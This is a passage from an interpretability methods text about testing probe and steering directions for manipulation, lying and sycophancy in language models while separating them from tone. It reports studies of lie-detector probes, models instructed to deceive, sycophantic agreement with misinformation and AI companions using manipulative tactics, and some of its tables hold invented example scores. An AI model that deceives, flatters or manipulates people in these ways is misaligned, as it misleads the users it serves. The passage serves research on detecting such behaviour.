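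## Testing a direction on the finished set

Once raters have confirmed that tone is balanced, researchers can use the set to test a direction. The direction may come from someone else's contrast set or from the set itself. If it comes from the set itself, the tests must use the held-out families.

### Scoring the four cells

The quickest test is to score every text with the direction and average the scores by cell. Subtracting the overall average and dividing by the standard deviation within cells makes different directions comparable. With invented scores, four directions might give:

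| Direction | Warm manipulator | Hostile manipulator | Kind truth-teller | Blunt truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Valence (coldness) | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixture | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Cold manipulation only | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All four directions score hostile manipulators two points higher than kind truth-tellers. If the scores are normally distributed, each direction has an AUC of 0.92 on that comparison, so an ordinary contrast set can't distinguish the four directions. For warm manipulators versus blunt truth-tellers, the AUCs are 0.92 for the trait direction, 0.08 for the coldness direction and 0.50 for the other two.

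The last two rows also have the same main effects, because each direction scores manipulators on average one point above truth-tellers and cold texts one point above warm ones. The rows differ only in the separate cells. In the mixture, manipulation adds one point in either tone. In the last row, it adds two points in cold texts and nothing in warm ones, so that direction would miss manipulation in warm texts.

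Each family gives one trait difference and one tone difference, so researchers can calculate intervals as they did for the tone gap. With 20 families and a standard deviation of 1.0, the 90% interval for the tone difference extends 0.39 points either way. A test with 20 families can therefore rule out a large valence component but not a small one.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* applied this kind of test to eight published probes for truth or deception, using only texts in which truth conflicted with something else. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compared a true answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", with a false one that followed it, "[11]". In Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight probes ranked the false answers above the true ones, with AUCs of 0.032 to 0.393. They had apparently learned to detect compliance with instructions.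 The eighth scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on one in which truth conflicted with the beliefs of a character the model was playing.

The study then trained a new probe on data that filled the missing cells. It started from an existing design in which the user asks for a fact and the reply is true or false, so the true reply is also the compliant one. It added questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, each with a true and a false reply. The AUC rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on the formatting test, and from 0.885 to 0.976 on replies that followed an instruction to play someone like a flat-earther. The new data also covered a third subject, so the extra cells may not account for the whole gain.

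The added questions made up a third of the data, so truth and compliance still agreed in two-thirds of the texts. By the formula for unequal counts, a difference in means would have given 2a + ⅔b, which still contains some of the confound. The new probe used logistic regression, which chooses weights to predict the label and so can give less weight to a cue that doesn't always match it.

Passing tests for known confounds doesn't rule out other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored near-perfectly on all three of the study's confound tests, but its AUC on the role-play replies was 0.171.

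### Fitting on warm texts and testing on cold ones

Researchers can also compute a direction from warm texts alone and use it to separate hostile manipulators from blunt truth-tellers in other families, then do the reverse. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) calls this kind of measure cross-condition generalization performance. Tone is constant within each half of the set, so it can't help the direction separate the texts unless manipulators and truth-tellers in the same half accidentally differ in valence.

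Leaked valence can make transfer look excellent, however. If the generator made every manipulative text a little colder, a direction for coldness would work in both tones. A further check is to score only the honest texts with the warm-text direction and see whether the cold ones rank above the warm ones. The AUCs below are invented:

| Result points to | Fit warm, test warm | Fit warm, test cold | Fit cold, test warm | Cold above warm, honest texts only |
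|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trait direction | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| A valence direction | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| A mixture | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Different directions in each tone | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

A high value in the last column could also mean that the model represents manipulation and coldness in overlapping ways. That explanation is more likely if human raters found the tone well balanced.

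Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, ran a transfer test in which the property of interest was itself a kind of valence, a good or bad outcome. Language models moved through a maze described in text until an unavoidable wind carried them onto a tile that added or subtracted 15 points. Half of the runs included an announcement of the landing tile three steps ahead. Afterward, a message gave the change in score, either as a signed number or as a sentence. Li and colleagues measured transfer as

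retained excess = (AUC on the other condition − 0.5) / (AUC on the fitting condition − 0.5)

In five models, directions from runs with number messages retained at least 0.87 of their excess when tested on runs with sentences. Directions from runs with sentences retained 0.37 to 0.88 on runs with number messages, which is a good reason to test both ways. Directions from announced runs retained only 0.24 to 0.55 on unannounced runs, although the models had just read the same number message in both.

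The retained excess can mislead when one condition is harder to read than the other. A fairer denominator is the excess of a direction fitted on the target condition. Li and colleagues' figures for runs with number messages allow both calculations:

| Model | Announced direction on announced runs | Announced direction on unannounced runs | Unannounced direction on unannounced runs | Retained excess | Share of the readable signal |
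|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.830 | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.827 | 0.598 | 0.692 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.751 | 0.584 | 0.579 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.886 | 0.711 | 0.942 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on mazes | 0.890 | 0.654 | 0.693 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

By the second measure, three models lose about half of the signal. Gemma loses none, but it had little to begin with. In every model except GPT-oss-20B, some of the apparent failure to transfer occurred because unannounced runs were harder to read.

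An editing experiment on Qwen3-4B gives more direct evidence that the earlier announcement matters. Li and colleagues swapped the announcements between good runs and their bad twins and changed nothing else. One turn after the wind, the gap between good and bad scores had slightly reversed. Swapping the sentences that reported the landing place had much less effect. A direction read from Ruth's message could similarly depend mostly on the scene before it, so the same messages are worth scoring without the scene.

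Jayabahu's ally-only probe transferred so poorly that it ranked rival prompts almost backward. On rival prompts, the true bit and the required answer are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for the two add up to 1. An AUC of 0.006 for truth is therefore an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer. Likewise, when researchers test an ordinary manipulation direction only on warm manipulators and blunt truth-tellers, its AUCs for manipulation and coldness add up to 1.

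The labels don't determine which property a probe will follow. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, ally-only probes had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Refitting the direction for each new condition can create differences too. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 versions of its instructions. Probes refitted for each version had AUCs on rival prompts from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the refitted and fixed probes both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly, but their AUCs on rival prompts were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. But some fixed directions that worked when the prompt stated the bit had AUCs as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it, so researchers should report results for both refitted and fixed directions.

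### Comparing the directions from the two tones

The cosine between the warm-text and cold-text directions, the two simple effects, shows how far manipulation has a common direction. Two errors affect it. Noise in each direction lowers the cosine, while using the same families for both raises it, because the warm and cold Ruth tell the same lie in the same words. Dividing the families into two random halves, 1 and 2, corrects for both:

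corrected cosine = cos(warm₁, cold₂) / √[cos(warm₁, warm₂) × cos(cold₁, cold₂)]

Suppose the warm direction from one half and the cold direction from the other have a cosine of 0.45, and the two same-tone cosines are 0.60 and 0.55. The corrected cosine is 0.45/√(0.60 × 0.55) ≈ 0.78. If the interaction is orthogonal to the main effect, it is about a third as long as the main effect. Averaging over several random splits gives a more stable estimate.

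A high cosine between the two tones' directions can still reflect valence, because coldness that leaks into both tones also raises it. Researchers should therefore compare the average of the two directions with the set's own coldness direction. A corrected cosine of 0.90 between the tones and 0.05 with coldness would point to a trait direction. Values of 0.95 between the tones and 0.90 with coldness would point to valence, and values of 0.90 and 0.50 would point to a mixture.

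Li and colleagues made a similar correction for noise when they compared directions from announced and unannounced runs in Qwen3-4B. The cosine was 0.94 in early layers, 0.75 at the layer they chose for their tests and 0.64 in later layers.

### Steering, with trait and tone measured separately

To test steering, researchers add the direction while the model writes new messages, then have one group of people rate manipulation and another rate warmth. The prompts should leave room for both ratings to rise or fall. Invented changes from the unsteered messages might be:

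| Direction added | Manipulation (1 to 7) | Warmth (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Valence (coldness) | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Mixture | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| Random, same length | 0.0 | −0.1 |

A mixed result is hard to interpret, because a model that starts to manipulate may also turn cold as a result. One can test this by adding the warmth direction at the same time, just strongly enough to restore the original level of warmth. If the messages are still manipulative, coldness alone wasn't causing the manipulation.

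Researchers should also test steering where it ought to change nothing. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* did this with a vector meant to help a model recognize contradictions. Applying the vector only to contradiction items raised accuracy to 100%. On items where one sentence followed from the other, it lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" to most of them. Adding the vector only at the final label gave the full improvement on contradictions, and adding it only during the reasoning gave none. For a manipulation direction, a comparable check is to ask for cold but honest messages, such as a formal notice, and see whether steering away from manipulation makes them warmer.

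Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. In Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues found that adding the outcome direction at a natural strength changed 3.8% of the model's moves, compared with at most 1% for each of eight random directions. But when they removed the direction, the difference between moves after good and bad announcements fell only slightly, from 0.313 to 0.303.

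A direction that detects a property well may still steer a model poorly. Jayabahu's directions show this at one layer of a model instructed to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, steering with the mixed-data direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.365 and 0.524. Steering with the ally-only direction, which detected truth less well, moved it between 0.161 and 0.929.

### Two studies of agreement

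Two studies of sycophancy used several of these tests and seem to disagree about whether sycophantic agreement has its own direction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the models had already answered correctly. It independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply contained praise. Agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 counted as sycophantic agreement, and agreeing that it is 6 counted as genuine agreement. The direction for each behavior was the average activation of replies that showed it minus the average of those that didn't.

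In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions had a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. They moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each agreement direction stayed below 0.2. The pattern was similar in four other models. The study didn't cross praise with tone. Replies with praise were probably warmer than those without, so the praise direction may partly represent warmth.

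The model's agreement rates before steering made it likely that steering would seem to separate the behaviors, whatever the direction represented. Averaged over layers, adding the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the most affected other behavior by 1.0. But the model had started out agreeing with all of the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so a direction that increased every kind of agreement could raise only the sycophantic kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the genuine direction by using it to reduce agreement, and a direction that reduced all agreement could likewise lower only the genuine kind.

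The evidence was better on a harder benchmark, where the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering. The sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behavior, and the genuine direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) compared items with similar starting rates. On one topic, a user told Llama-3-8B-Instruct that cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, that dogs are better than cats. Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model usually agreed with both sides. Buchan then pooled all topics, subtracted the average layer 8 activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, and steered with the difference.

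Before steering, the model agreed with 93% of sycophantic items and 96% of true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Steering reduced the first rate by 89% and the second by 14%. The direction therefore affected sycophantic agreement far more, but was not specific to it. The two kinds of agreement occupied different parts of the activation space. Their similarity was 0.15 to 0.20, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. Yet the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both.

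The cell-mean model suggests that these geometric results are compatible. Let t be whether the reply agrees with the user and v whether it is correct. If all four combinations are equally common, directions built by Vennemeyer and colleagues' method are

genuine agreement: (4/3)(a + b + c)

sycophantic agreement: (4/3)(a − b − c)

If a is orthogonal to b + c, their cosine is

(|a|² − |b + c|²) / (|a|² + |b + c|²)

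This cosine is 0.99 when a is about 14 times as long as b + c, and 0.07 when the two are nearly the same length. In the second case, each direction still has a cosine of 0.73 with a, the general agreement direction. Buchan's pooled direction is roughly −2a, which would overlap equally with both kinds. So a cosine near zero between two such directions doesn't show that they have nothing in common. Balanced main effects avoid this problem.

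Other differences may matter too. Layer 8 falls in the range where Vennemeyer and colleagues could not yet separate the two kinds of agreement. Buchan's sycophantic items were mostly matters of taste, while the comparison items were settled facts, so the two sets may occupy different regions of activation space partly because their subjects differ. The sycophancy also depended on a prompt that asked the model to talk like a friend. With a neutral prompt, agreement on those topics fell from 93% to 5%. Someone could settle the question by computing both kinds of direction in one model, at several layers, and steering from matched starting rates.

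### Balancing the texts or projecting valence out

Instead of writing balanced texts, researchers can compute a direction d from an ordinary contrast set and subtract its component along a valence direction u of length 1:

d′ = d − (d·u)u

This works perfectly if u is exactly right and the trait doesn't overlap with valence. Suppose instead that u has a cosine of ρ with the true valence direction b, that b is r times as long as a, and that both b and u are orthogonal to a. The repaired direction then has a cosine with the true trait of

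1/√(1 + r²(1 − ρ²))

This is the earlier formula for an imperfectly balanced set, with √(1 − ρ²) in place of the valence gap s. For r = 2:

| Cosine of u with true valence | Equivalent valence gap in a crossed set | Cosine with the true trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

A valence direction therefore needs a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction to do as well as a crossed set whose gap is a fifth of the full range. A direction computed from emotion stories is unlikely to be that accurate for the tone of messages between flatmates. Researchers can compute a better one from the crossed set, but with that set they can already compute the balanced trait direction.

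Projection is more useful after balancing, when a and b overlap. In Lu's study of correct and endorsed answers, even the balanced direction ranked the conflicting cases backward, which can happen when a·b is larger than |a|². Let a′ be what remains of a after removing its component along b. Scoring the same difference, 2a − 2b, with 2a′ gives 4|a′|², which can't be negative. But projection also removes whatever part of the trait lay along b, and if that was most of it, the remaining direction may be too weak to use.

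Experiments on trait vectors suggest that making directions perpendicular often does little to separate behaviors. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that orthogonalizing trait vectors removed their geometric overlap but barely changed what the models did. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers removed one behavior's direction from the steering vector for another, but steering still produced both behaviors, with the unintended one appearing at rates of up to 80%. The two behaviors may be linked in later layers, which removing a direction from the steering vector doesn't alter.

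Orthogonalizing can also weaken the intended effect. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found correlations as high as 0.682 between directions for the Big Five personality traits. Orthogonalizing all the directions weakened steering so much that they did it only for pairs with correlations above 0.5.

Conversely, overlapping directions sometimes steer fairly selectively. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a "nervous" vector that correlated at 0.601 with a "careless" one but affected nervousness more than carelessness. Cosines are therefore a poor substitute for measuring trait and tone in the steered text.

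Projection also can't supply missing examples. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) orthogonalized directions for warmth and sycophancy and found almost no training examples in the region for warm but not sycophantic text. Anyone who steers into that region assumes that the two effects add, as do researchers who fill an empty cell by calculation.

None of these studies compares projection with balanced texts for the same trait. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* proposes both as remedies for its label confound but tests neither. The best evidence for changing the data comes from the retrained lie detector, which improved on role-play replies as well as on the confounds it was designed to handle. A reasonable approach is to balance the texts first, then project out any remaining overlap with tone and report results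 with and without the projection.

### Manipulation and honesty with human-rated tone

No published study appears to have tested a manipulation or honesty direction on texts that cross the trait with human-rated tone. The crossed designs described here vary agreement, correctness, outcomes or compliance instead. Cheng and colleagues crossed sycophancy with a friendly style, but they studied people's reactions rather than a model's activations.

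*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) is the closest comparison that uses human ratings. People rated messages from AI companions separately for manipulation, sentiment and politeness. Messages that used manipulative tactics were rated more manipulative than a control message. The study also estimated how much each rating explained people's reactions, such as how liable they thought the company was. For three tactics, including appeals to the fear of missing out, manipulation had at least twice the weight of sentiment or politeness. For coercive restraint and pressure to respond, manipulation and sentiment had similar weights, possibly because those messages were more openly negative.

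These results suggest that readers can tell manipulation from an unpleasant tone, at least when the manipulation is subtle. But the tactics differed in tone, so a crossed version would need each tactic in both warm and cold wording, along with honest messages that make the same request.
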